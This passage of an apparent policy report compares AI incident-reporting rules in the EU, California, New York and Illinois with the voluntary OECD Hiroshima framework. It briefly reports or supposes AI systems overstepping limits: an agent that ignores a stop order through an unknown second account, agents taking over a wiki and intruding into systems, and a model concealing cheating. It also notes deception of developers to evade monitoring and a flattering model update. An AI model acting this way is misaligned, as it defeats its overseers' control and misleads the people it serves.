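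The amendments also ban providers from selling any AI system, high-risk or not, that foreseeably produces sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, unless the provider has reasonable safeguards. Under the European Union's explanatory notes, those safeguards include detecting abuse, acting on complaints and correcting misuse that the provider has observed or that others have reported. A provider that tested its image generator carefully and then ignored complaints could therefore violate the ban.

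### General-purpose models and the EU's code of practice

The EU's rules for general-purpose models have applied to model developers since 2 August 2025. The strictest rules cover models with "systemic risk", which the EU presumes when training used more than 10^25 computing operations. Under Article 55, developers of these models must track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay". The AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules in August 2026, and ComplexDiscovery noted that the amendments did not change that date.

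"Without undue delay" is almost as vague as the Hiroshima code's "appropriate". The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission in 2025, specifies what it means. Developers can choose whether to sign the Code of Practice, but the legal duties it covers are mandatory. Those that sign can cite it as evidence of compliance, while those that refuse must show the AI Office in some other way that they obey the law.

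Signatories send a first report within a period that depends on the harm:

- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights or a model copying itself out;
- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law.

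The period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved. Updates are due at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report is due within 60 days of the resolution. Signatories keep their documentation for at least five years.

The two-day limit seems strict but reasonable, because an early report can be short and a power company in the next country may need the warning. It is harder to defend giving a developer twice as long to report a death as a stolen model. The code probably does so because a thief can misuse a stolen model at once, whereas it can take weeks to establish whether a chatbot contributed to a death. Even so, a fault that has killed one person may be about to kill another, and the code could have dealt with that case separately, as the American states did.

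The code of practice also gives more detail than the Hiroshima code on how to find problems. It suggests methods such as user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, bounties, and searches of public forums for signs of misuse. Signatories must give enough independent evaluators free access to their models after release and may not retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators who follow certain conditions. This form of safe harbour protects only evaluators to whom the company has given access, not everyone who finds a flaw.

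### California, New York and Illinois

The three American laws are close relatives. All of them apply to "frontier developers", which train models with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. All of them use the same definition of a critical safety incident, which first appeared in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). There are four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or theft or alteration of them, that results in death or bodily injury;
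- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk involves a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

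Only the fourth kind resembles a near miss. This explains how Californian officials could conclude that the attack on Hugging Face fell below their threshold, since a break-in that injures nobody and costs less than $1 billion counts only if the model was deceiving its own developer in a sufficiently dangerous way.

California's law has applied since 1 January 2026. A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

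The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, normally gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The period runs from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or from when it learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. This starting point may matter more than the period's length, because a developer can't safely investigate for a month and then claim that it has only just discovered the incident. The "or" leaves some doubt about which moment counts if the two differ. Illinois lawmakers removed that doubt by keeping only the reasonable-belief test.

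Illinois' governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)* (2026). The law takes effect at the start of 2027, with the same deadlines as New York's. From 1 January 2028, it adds an annual independent audit of large frontier developers, meaning those with revenue above $500 million. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls Illinois the first state to require such an audit.

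Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor can see unredacted documents. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

The audit covers the section of the law on safety frameworks and published reports, but not the separate section that requires developers to report incidents. Auditors will see incident handling only indirectly, because a large developer's framework must describe how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and the developer must follow it. An auditor could therefore find that a company ignored its own procedure, but is not required to check whether the company reported every reportable incident to the state.

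None of the three laws contains a general duty to monitor released models. California and New York also rely on the developer's own framework, so a large developer largely writes its own monitoring rules and is then legally bound by them. This is stronger than the Hiroshima code, which carries no penalties, but it also gives developers a legal reason to promise little.

Under these laws, members of the public can report critical safety incidents directly to the state, including when a developer has ignored their report. Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center already has a portal for this. The state must review reports from developers but may choose whether to review those from the public.

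### The binding rules compared

| Rules | Who must report | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (in practice from December 2027 or August 2028) | Providers; deployers must also raise the alarm | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible infrastructure disruption; breach of fundamental rights law | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | National market surveillance authority | €15 million or 3% of turnover where the AI Office enforces; otherwise depends on national law |
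| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk (since August 2025), with the code of practice | Developers of those models | The same harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | "Without undue delay"; for signatories 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | €15 million or 3% of turnover, for breaching the Act |
| California SB 53 (since January 2026) | Frontier developers | Four kinds of critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority for the 24-hour warning | $1 million per violation |
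| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Frontier developers | The same four kinds | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | An office in the Department of Financial Services; a suitable authority for the 24-hour warning | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027; audits from 2028) | Frontier developers | The same four kinds | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Emergency management agency and Attorney General; a suitable authority for the 24-hour warning | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

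The American penalties apply only to large frontier developers. A company that trains a frontier model and earns less than $500 million a year has to report incidents, but faces no fine under these laws if it doesn't. Such a company is still not small in any ordinary sense, since it can afford 10^26 operations of computing.

For a company with annual revenue of $4 billion, 3% is $120 million, while the American fine for a first missed report is at most $1 million, or 0.025% of revenue. Publicity from a state attorney general's lawsuit would probably worry such a company more than the fine.

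### A heating failure in January 2028

Suppose an American laboratory with that revenue develops a frontier model and has signed the EU's code of practice. A software firm in Lyon builds an agent on the model to control district heating, and a French heating company uses it. On the night of Monday 10 January 2028, the agent misreads a sensor and starts closing valves. Engineers order it to stop, but it continues through a second account they didn't know it could use. Pipes freeze and burst, part of the network is beyond repair, and an elderly resident dies of cold. By noon on Tuesday, all three companies know what happened.

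Leaving aside energy and cybersecurity law, and assuming that the agent is too new for the grace period, they would face these deadlines:

- **Immediately:** The heating company tells the software firm and then the French market surveillance authority.
- **Noon on Wednesday 12 January:** The laboratory warns a public safety authority if more people are in imminent danger, for instance because another city uses the same agent. All three American laws contain this 24-hour duty.
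- **Thursday 13 January:** The software firm reports to the French authority and the laboratory reports to the AI Office, both under the two-day limit for infrastructure.
- **Noon on Friday 14 January:** The laboratory reports to New York's new office and to the Illinois agency and Attorney General.
- **Wednesday 26 January:** The laboratory's 15 days in California run out.
- **Thursday 10 February:** If the case is still open, the laboratory owes the AI Office an update, and later a final report.

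The laboratory therefore has to notify four governments, counting the EU as one, about a death that happened outside all four jurisdictions. Deciding whether the event qualifies is harder than reporting it. The American forms, for example, mainly require the date, the reason the event qualifies and a short description.

The American lawmakers did not define "loss of control". The laboratory could argue that the model acted within its permissions and that the fault lay in the second account, which the software firm had created. The software firm could reply that an agent that continues after an order to stop is out of control in any normal sense. Since New York and Illinois require a report on reasonable belief, the laboratory would be wise to report before disputing whether control was lost. In Europe, a similar question is whether the damage was "irreversible". If it wasn't, the deadline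 would depend on the death alone, and both companies would have until 21 January to report.

These duties depend on the harm and the date of the accident. If nobody had been hurt and the repairs had cost €40 million, the laboratory would probably have no duty to the three states, though both European reports could still be due. If the same accident happened in January 2027, the software firm would in practice have no duty under Article 73, because the high-risk rules would not yet apply, but the laboratory's duties would be the same as in 2028.

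These AI laws would hardly cover the incidents used most often as examples earlier in this report. The parcel and invoice thefts involved neither injuries nor systems that the AI Act counts as high-risk, so the companies would mainly have to deal with data protection law. Even if the AI laws had been in force in June 2025, they would not have required OpenAI to tell anyone about the Tumbler Ridge account when it banned the user. The 24-hour warning applies only once there is a critical safety incident, and a threatening conversation isn't one, even if it suggests that the user may be planning violence.

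Voluntary practice therefore matters most for ordinary harms. A chatbot that gives out people's addresses or bad medical advice can hurt many people one at a time without ever causing an incident large enough to be reported to a state government.

### What CeSIA's mapping measures

Companies that operate in Europe may have already answered part of the Hiroshima questionnaire for the EU. The Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a French research centre, compared the questionnaire with the EU's requirements in June 2026. *Bridging frameworks* (Ségerie and Salter, 2026) reports that 80% of version 2.0's questions refer to matters that the AI Act or its code of practice covers. Of these questions, 58% align strongly or partly with the EU's requirements.

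The 58% of questions that align strongly or partly are a share of the 80% that touch on EU requirements, so they make up about 46% of all the questions. If CeSIA counted the form's 31 numbered questions, about 25 touch on EU requirements and 14 or 15 of those align. The other ten or so share little more than a subject with EU law. Because the 58% includes partial alignment, the number of questions a company could answer by copying from its EU documents may be much smaller.

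Ségerie and Salter conclude that a company that has prepared evidence for the EU can reuse much of it in a Hiroshima report. The mapping supports this, since a developer that has written an incident procedure for the code of practice can describe the same procedure in answer to question 23A.

CeSIA's percentages measure how much of the questionnaire EU law covers, not the reverse. A company could answer all 31 questions and still lack the monitoring plan that Article 72 requires, or miss the two-day deadline. Even where the questionnaire and the law address the same subject, their standards can differ. Question 13 and Article 72 are both about monitoring after release, but a company can satisfy the question by ticking a box.

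The percentages also cover the EU's rules as a whole, and no single company is subject to all of them. A firm that sells an invoice assistant, for example, does not develop a model with systemic risk and probably does not provide a high-risk system, so the overlap that applies to it could be close to zero.

### Whether voluntary reporting adds anything to the law

The best argument for keeping a voluntary report alongside the law is that it reaches organisations the law doesn't cover. Only a handful of companies count as frontier developers under American law, and the EU's monitoring duties for high-risk systems apply only to particular uses. The Hiroshima framework is also open to small firms and deployers. The OECD has been collecting answers since 2025, while the EU's high-risk rules have been delayed by at least 16 months.

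The other advantage is publicity. Ségerie and Salter stress that the Hiroshima reports are public as well as voluntary, while incident reports to the three American states are exempt from public records laws. California will publish an annual summary, first due on 1 January 2027 according to *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Johnson (2025) points out in CalMatters that readers won't learn which models were involved. New York's first summary is due in 2028 and Illinois' in 2029. These summaries will give little help to a business customer choosing between two suppliers, but the customer can compare the suppliers' Hiroshima reports if both have filed one.

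This advantage is smaller than it seems, because the OECD publishes descriptions of general practice, while states keep the facts about particular incidents confidential.

Critics can fairly object that the companies with the most to report already report elsewhere. A frontier developer may have to publish a safety framework for California, another version for New York, and from 2028 an audit summary for Illinois. It also has to document its models for the AI Office and answer its large customers' questions. Each extra form takes time from people who could be investigating incidents, and descriptions of the same practice written for five different readers will eventually differ slightly. A government that sees a full set of voluntary reports may also conclude that it can do without a law.

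Lawmakers have tried to limit duplication among their own rules. All three states can let a developer meet its incident-reporting duties by following an equivalent federal rule, if one is adopted. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the states' shared approach as the basis for a national standard. The OECD has no similar way to accept a document that a company has already published under one of these laws. It could fairly easily let respondents attach a dated copy of the relevant section, which would also avoid links to web pages that change.

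The duplication argument is strong for perhaps a dozen large developers but weak for nearly everyone else. The Hiroshima report may be the only time anyone asks a deployer or small application developer outside the high-risk categories how it monitors its AI. Reporting also takes the least work for the companies that complain of duplication, because they have already written most of the answers.

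The laws may make some of the voluntary answers more reliable. California bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. The ban covers more than the documents the state requires, so it could apply to answers in a Hiroshima report. A large developer could face a penalty of up to $1 million. New York and Illinois have the same rule. It excuses reasonable statements made in good faith, and it wouldn't cover an exaggerated claim about a complaints channel for a shopping assistant. But a state attorney general could act against a large laboratory that reports monitoring for biological misuse when it does none.

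## What the published reports show and how far they can be checked

Organisations describe their own practices in the Hiroshima reports, mostly in general terms. They seldom include a date, a figure or a named case that an outsider could compare with other evidence. Readers therefore have little to help them notice a false report, and a state attorney general can act on one only after somebody does.

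### Who has reported

Between February and April 2025, 19 organisations submitted reports, according to the OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI*. The total reached 25 by the end of the year. Participation rose with version 2.0 of the reporting form. More than 50 organisations had pledged to use it by the time it came out, and the OECD received 31 reports between June and September. Its public list shows four more by 19 November, for a total of 35 that year.

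Of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025, 16 reported again in 2026, apparently including Google. The other nine, including Amazon, SoftBank and the Israeli developer AI21, had not done so by 19 November. No French organisation reported in 2025, but ten of the 19 newcomers in 2026 are French. France held the G7 presidency that year and the OECD launched the new version in Paris, so a host government can probably do a lot to recruit local companies. No organisation from the United Kingdom or Italy, both G7 members, is listed in either year.

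The OECD named about 55 organisations that had promised to use the new form, but only about 20 of them had a report on the list by 19 November. More may follow, because the OECD accepts reports at any time and plans to analyse those that arrive by 15 January 2027.

Among the developers of the most capable models, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and apparently Google have reported in both years, and Canada's Cohere joined in 2026. Meta and xAI have never reported. Mistral AI has pledged to report but hasn't yet, and Amazon hasn't published the second report it pledged. Chinese developers can't take part because of where they are based.

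The absence of Meta and Mistral is odd because both helped to write the first questionnaire. *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025) lists them among 17 organisations that contributed to it. Bogen and colleagues found that fewer than half of the 17 submitted a report in the first round. Meta and Mistral have both released open-weight models, which are the hardest to monitor, so their answers would have been among the most useful.

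Few small organisations took part in the first round. Bogen and colleagues counted 18 large enterprises among the first 24 respondents, three medium-sized ones and three with fewer than ten employees, so none had between 10 and 49. Alliancy's *Hiroshima AI cherche encore ses locuteurs pour devenir un standard mondial*, a French press report from the launch of version 2.0, called the first year's result modest and closer to a starting point.

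Reporting is voluntary, so the reports can't show how common a practice is across the industry. A company that does no monitoring has little reason to submit a report. Even if 90% of respondents said they had a channel for outsiders to report problems, the share among all eligible companies could be far lower.

### What the OECD found in the first reports

The first 24 reports total 500 pages, according to page counts in an appendix by Bogen and colleagues. The shortest, from the German consultancy Data Privacy and AI, has nine pages, and the longest, from Microsoft, has 60. Half have 17 pages or fewer.

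*How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, September 2025), the OECD's main study of the published reports, covers the first 20. The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* summarises ten of its findings. On work after release, the summary mentions incident response plans, collaboration within the industry and a greater willingness to share lessons from failures. Companies that sell to consumers tend to publish documents about their models, while those that sell to other businesses mostly disclose such information in contracts. The parcel company might therefore learn about its supplier's monitoring from a contract that its own customers don't see.

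The OECD also found that real-time monitoring was widespread, but listed it among cybersecurity practices, next to penetration testing. There, it may mean watching servers for intruders. The parcel thief did not need to break into a server, and a company could watch for intruders very well without ever examining what its chatbot tells people.

Some of the OECD's wording suggests a trend, which a first round of reports can't establish because there are no earlier ones to compare it with. In *Shaping trustworthy AI*, the OECD described incident management as "becoming increasingly transparent" on the grounds that several companies publish updates and share threat information, but the post doesn't give the number of companies. In a press release about the later study, the OECD (2025) said that leading developers were taking significant steps to make their systems more robust and secure. The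 evidence shows only that the developers reported taking such steps.

Version 2.0 has made exact counts possible, but a precise count of what organisations report about themselves is still self-reporting.

### Three companies, one set of questions

OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic published their first reports on 15 April 2025, all on the same form. The table compares their answers in the form's first section, which covers identifying and evaluating risks as well as reports from outsiders.

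| Subject | OpenAI | Microsoft | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the full report | 30 pages | 60 pages | 10 pages |
| Finding problems after release | Classifiers, rules, content review, and manual and automated analysis | Product teams must collect users' feedback and triage problems; automation speeds up action on well-understood ones | Refers readers to its website |
| Receiving reports from outsiders | Disclosure policy, a feedback form for model behaviour, and a bug bounty | Security response centre with an online portal, and bug bounties that include AI products | Refers readers to its website |
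| Acting on what it finds | Limits abuse on the platform and uses the lessons to improve its models' defences | Specialists coordinate root-cause analysis, mitigation and communication, usually followed by a postmortem | Refers readers to its website |
| Using incident reports to identify risks | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is the most specific of the three. It lists the steps in order: a report, an expert assessment, a response team and a written review. Microsoft also stated that every product team must have a repeatable process for problems that arise after release. An auditor could test that claim by choosing a product and asking to see its process. Microsoft was less definite about the written review, stating that it "typically" carries out a postmortem but not explaining when it doesn't.

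OpenAI's report names more tools but describes fewer steps. OpenAI wrote that it uses classifiers and manual analysis, but not who decides that a pattern of misuse is serious, or how soon. In an answer on testing, it wrote that important findings after release "can be fed back" into updates, classifiers or policies, which would be true whether this happened every week or once a year. OpenAI answered the question about whether outsiders could report risks and incidents by referring to its answer on red teaming, although it had described its reporting channels in a different answer.

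Anthropic's report mostly refers readers to its website. Of the nine questions on the 2025 form about work after release, the company answered seven only by naming sections of its online Transparency Hub and one with "yes". On the remaining question, about sharing information on incidents, it added that it had signed the Frontier Model Forum's agreement, but it didn't say in the answer itself whether it reports incidents publicly.

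Nearly all the figures in these answers are about work before release. OpenAI reported that more than 100 outside testers, speaking 45 languages, had examined GPT-4o before its launch. It also listed the frequency of flagged outputs among its risk measures but did not give the figure. Microsoft described its automated tests at length and reported how often other developers had copied one of its testing tools. Neither company said in this section how many reports it had received from outsiders or how long it took to deal with them.

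OpenAI was more exact when it wrote that it runs a classifier for new child sexual abuse material on all images that users upload or generate. A single unscanned product would make this claim false. Few other statements in the three reports could so easily be false, which is a large part of why this one is informative.

General statements in a report can be true and still leave out what matters. OpenAI began releasing the flattering update to GPT-4o nine days after its report was published. The company had written that it relies on monitoring and users' feedback after release, and this is how staff noticed the problem. But readers could not have learned from its answers on testing that no release test measured sycophancy.

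Small organisations are harder to compare with these companies. Bogen and colleagues found that Data Privacy and AI mainly described how it advises clients. TELUS Digital, a large service provider, wrote 43 pages but marked several sections as not applicable because it doesn't deploy advanced AI systems. The smaller developers often gave detailed answers on testing and much less detail on who is responsible for what. But they tended to answer on the form itself, whereas large firms with a lot of published material preferred to link to it.

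### Why the answers stay general

Bogen and colleagues published the most thorough outside study of the framework in January 2026. They reviewed the 24 reports then available, collected 110 survey responses, and interviewed developers, deployers, civil society groups and people who had helped design the framework. They concluded that most answers in the reports were high-level and hard to verify. Organisations described their testing programmes but rarely gave error rates or other results that would show whether the programmes worked.

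They also found that most organisations didn't clearly separate what they already did from what they planned or were trying out. The sentence "we review agent logs for unusual activity" could describe a team that has done this since 2024 or a pilot that one department will start in the spring. The distinction is easy to make. Microsoft, for example, introduced its planned improvements to testing with "looking ahead".

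The form was partly to blame. Many questions were about whether an organisation did something, so a respondent could answer properly without explaining how. Respondents also didn't know what they were supposed to describe. Thirteen wrote about the entire company, one focused on a specific model and ten mixed the two. Eight wrote mainly as developers and six as deployers, while the others combined roles or took another approach. A reader can't tell which company monitors more if one describes its monitoring of a single chatbot and another describes its policy for 300 products.

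Another reason, which Ema and colleagues found in their interviews, is that respondents wrote for different readers. Some had international bodies or regulators in mind, others business customers or the public. An engineer at a customer's firm might want to know how long the supplier keeps logs, while a diplomat might be satisfied to learn that the company supports the code. Many respondents valued the report mostly because it made their own departments talk to one another. Several also found the purpose of some questions unclear and didn't know how much detail to give.

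Neither study is representative. Researchers were the largest group in the survey, and about half of the respondents knew of the framework but not in detail. Ema and colleagues interviewed people from 11 large companies, seven Japanese and four American, for 30 to 45 minutes each. The eight organisations they couldn't interview included Anthropic and all three of the smallest firms. But the main complaint doesn't depend on the samples, because anyone can check the reports for figures.

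Companies may also be vague on purpose. Bogen and colleagues noticed that some developers under intense public scrutiny, with plenty of staff to write a detailed report, gave less detail than smaller firms did. These developers relied on their own safety frameworks and other documents, and remained vague about how these work in practice. A company that has already published 200 pages may see no point in repeating them. But it can also choose which documents to publish, and linking to them lets it avoid answering the exact question.

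### What version 2.0 fixes

The OECD responded to many of these complaints in the new form. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, had attributed the wide variation between reports partly to the unstructured questionnaire, and the tick-boxes directly address that lack of structure.

| Complaint about the first version | Change in 2026 | Does it solve the problem? |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents didn't know whether to answer as developers or deployers | The OECD sorts questions by role | Largely |
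| Readers couldn't compare free-form answers | Tick-boxes combined with free text | Yes for whether a practice exists, much less for its quality |
| Small firms lacked time and expertise | A simpler form | Partly; more small firms may report, but they still need to know their suppliers' practices |
| Planned and existing practices ran together | A box for controls that an organisation has not yet introduced, in the question on agents | Only for agents |
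| Reports contained few results | Respondents can name the tools and metrics they use | No, because they needn't give the results |
| Readers couldn't find similar organisations | Search by keyword, country and reporting period | Partly; readers can't filter by role or size |
| Nobody verified the answers | None | No |

The changes have mostly made the reports easier to complete and compare, and less so to verify. That probably reflects who took part in the revision. According to IT Brief Australia, Microsoft contributed to the informal, OECD-led task force that developed version 2.0. A voluntary scheme needs advice from the companies that report, since they know which questions nobody can answer, but those companies are unlikely to push for questions such as how long their slowest repair took.

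Microsoft has argued that inconsistent measurement is a major gap in the industry. If large companies are serious about this, they could agree on a few figures to report and publish them at the same time, so that none looks worse just for going first.

### The objection to ranking

Participants have been much clearer about not wanting the reports ranked than about what they do want. At a meeting at the University of Tokyo in June 2025, Ema and colleagues presented some evaluation criteria and a sample ranking of the reports, and some of those present objected strongly. Participants also told the OECD that a ranking could penalise honesty and deter organisations from reporting.

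Ranking companies by number of incidents would reward them for not looking for incidents. National and industrial differences also matter, because a telecommunications operator and a model developer can have good reasons for quite different practices. Ema and colleagues concluded that the framework should give organisations credit for being open, and that external audits might belong in a separate scheme.

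However, most of the people who objected were those whose reports would have been ranked. Without comparison, a company that handles incidents well gains little over one that merely writes well. Bogen and colleagues point out that careful companies then have less reason to take part, while those with gaps in their practices may prefer reports that readers can't compare.

Judging the clarity of the answers would avoid some of these problems. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models scores developers' disclosures item by item. The first item in its *OpenAI Transparency Report* is how OpenAI acquired its training data. OpenAI had stated that the data came from public information, partners, users and its own trainers. This answer, which the OECD would publish without comment, scored 0, presumably because it was too general.

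A clarity score for monitoring could give credit for naming the responsible team, stating how long the company keeps logs and describing one real incident. It wouldn't penalize a company for having incidents, but a company with poor engineers might still score well by writing clearly. Outsiders may produce a cruder ranking anyway, because version 2.0 lets anyone count the ticked boxes. A company that honestly left boxes empty would rank lowest.

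### What the OECD checks

An organisation that submits a report must attest that everything in it is accurate to the best of its knowledge at the time. The OECD then checks that the organisation is in an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that the links work. It doesn't assess whether the answers are true. It may ask for supporting information that it won't publish, and for an additional submission between annual reports.

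Organisations that endorse the code and complete a report appear under the "HAIP Brand", a public list with their names and logos. The OECD warns that being listed is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance, but a business customer who sees the HAIP Brand on a supplier's website may well not read that warning.

The OECD may remove an organisation from the brand page for any of four reasons:

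- the organisation turns out not to be based in an eligible country;
- it has gone more than a year without completing a report;
- it doesn't respond in time to a request for an additional submission;
- it gave information that was not accurate and true to the best of its knowledge, or acted in a way that doesn't match its report.

The last reason is surprisingly strong for a voluntary scheme, because it covers conduct as well as statements. But the OECD's published rules don't explain who would investigate or how someone could complain. The rule also favours vague answers, because it is much harder to show that a company broke a promise to respond "appropriately" to reports of flaws than a promise to acknowledge every report within two days.

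The one-year rule is easier to apply, and the OECD seems to have applied it leniently. The 14 returning organisations whose first reports date from February to April 2025 all took more than a year to submit the next one. They had good reason, because the OECD was revising the form and didn't release the new version until the end of May 2026. The nine organisations that haven't returned were also past the limit by early December. Their old reports are still available as a useful record, but the list of reports has no column showing which reports are out of date or which organisations the OECD has delisted.

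A report submitted on time can still be out of date when readers see it. All 31 reports from the summer of 2026 have a publication date of 2 October. Anthropic's covers the second quarter, so it predates the company's July disclosure that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. A customer would want to know what changed afterwards, and the OECD could have used its power to request an additional submission.

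### What a reader can check

Outsiders can easily check some claims using public information, but checking others requires access to the company. The table gives examples from the three 2025 reports.

| Claim | What an outsider can check | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI has a bug bounty on the platform Bugcrowd | That it exists, what it covers and what it pays | How quickly OpenAI repairs the flaws people report |
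| OpenAI scans all images for new child sexual abuse material | Almost nothing, since a test would mean handling illegal images | Whether the scan covers every product, and how much it misses |
| Microsoft's product teams must triage users' reports | Whether a product has a feedback button | Whether every team obeys the rule |
| Microsoft typically carries out a postmortem after an incident | Any postmortems it chooses to publish | How often it doesn't carry one out |
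| Anthropic has signed an agreement to share information on threats | That the Frontier Model Forum counts it as a member | What Anthropic has shared, and how soon |

In each case, an outsider can tell that a policy or channel exists but not how well it works. They could test a reporting channel by submitting a real flaw and timing the reply, but one slow reply might be bad luck, so a fair test would need dozens of real flaws.

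Linked pages can also change after submission, so a reader needs an archived copy to see what Anthropic's website contained when the company submitted its 2025 report. The OECD checks only that links work at submission. It could store a copy of each linked page at little cost, though it would need the organisations' permission.

Press coverage sometimes lets readers check claims that they couldn't check from the reports alone. Microsoft named coordinated vulnerability disclosure among its commitments in 2025. A year later, its subsidiary GitHub paid a researcher for reporting a flaw in a coding agent but published no advisory. Microsoft hadn't promised an advisory for every flaw, so this doesn't make its report false, but a customer could reasonably ask when the company does publish one.

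### Testing the reports against what happened

Publicly known incidents are probably the best evidence of how a company handles incidents, but someone has to disclose them first. The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (2026) recounts two cases involving OpenAI. Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki in spring 2026, and that OpenAI officials knew about it but decided not to disclose it. OpenAI also acknowledged an intrusion into RubyGems, a software package repository, only after others had reported it publicly.

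OpenAI's explanation was that the wiki activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. It then promised criteria for disclosing unauthorised activity that falls short of a security breach, so it had been deciding what to disclose without such criteria, or at least without suitable ones. No question on the Hiroshima form would have revealed the episode.

The six reports that OpenAI published in September 2026 describe individual cases, the earliest from October 2025. OpenAI itself noted that they don't show how often its models misbehave and aren't a complete account of the cases it knew about. They are still more informative than a questionnaire answer, since readers learn what the model did. In one, an unreleased model passed on instructions to ignore OpenAI's rules and conceal cheating.

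Outside researchers have also compared companies' disclosures, whether or not the companies submitted a Hiroshima report. In its 2025 comparison of safety practices, the Future of Life Institute found no information on a framework for reporting serious incidents at OpenAI, which had submitted its first Hiroshima report seven months earlier. The finding is consistent with OpenAI's report, because a company can receive reports from outsiders without having public rules on when to notify a government. But a reader who saw only the Hiroshima answers on reporting channels could easily have assumed that OpenAI had such rules too.

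Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and civil society, focuses on the period after release. According to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026), Jacob Pratt and Albert Tanjaya used more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports to assess 13 foundation model providers for the organisation. They looked at whether the providers share information on usage, support research into effects on society, and report incidents and violations of their policies.

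A company can't avoid this sort of review by declining to take part, which is a clear advantage over the OECD's framework. The researchers can also apply the same criteria to every company. But they mostly have to rely on public information, so a company that investigates every incident thoroughly but publishes nothing will look the same as one that doesn't investigate at all.

### Assessors inside the companies

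Checking the quality of monitoring requires access to the records, and two developers began giving outsiders more access in late 2026. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had access similar to that of its employees. It compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

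OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which each work within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

An assessor with this kind of access could answer questions that cannot be settled with a questionnaire. She could pick 20 reports of flaws at random and measure how long each flaw took to fix. She could look for incidents that staff had rated as minor and ask why, or search the logs for a known type of misuse and see whether the company's own monitoring had caught it. Because METR works at both companies, it could also compare them, if its agreements allow that.

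Whether assessors will do any of this depends on their scope. They may spend their time on dangerous capabilities or on whether models try to evade control, which are urgent subjects too, and never look at customers' complaints. Assessors are also less independent than bank examiners, because a bank can't choose its examiners or negotiate what they look at. An assessor whose access depends on the company's goodwill may hesitate to publish something embarrassing. The right to publish without a veto reduces this danger but doesn't remove it.

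Resident assessors would make no sense for a software firm with 12 employees, but the OECD could use a much simpler check for such firms. It can already request supporting information, which it doesn't publish. Each year it could choose five of the 35 organisations at random and ask each for the record of one incident or reported flaw, with personal details removed. Every organisation would then have a one-in-seven chance of having to show that its process had worked at least once.

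The check needn't involve technical judgement. A clerk could compare the date a report arrived with the date of the repair, and the second invoice firm would have had to hand over a ticket opened in March that nobody read until October. The OECD might still object that it has neither the staff nor the mandate to judge what it received, and that readers would take even a small check as an endorsement. Some organisations might also drop out.
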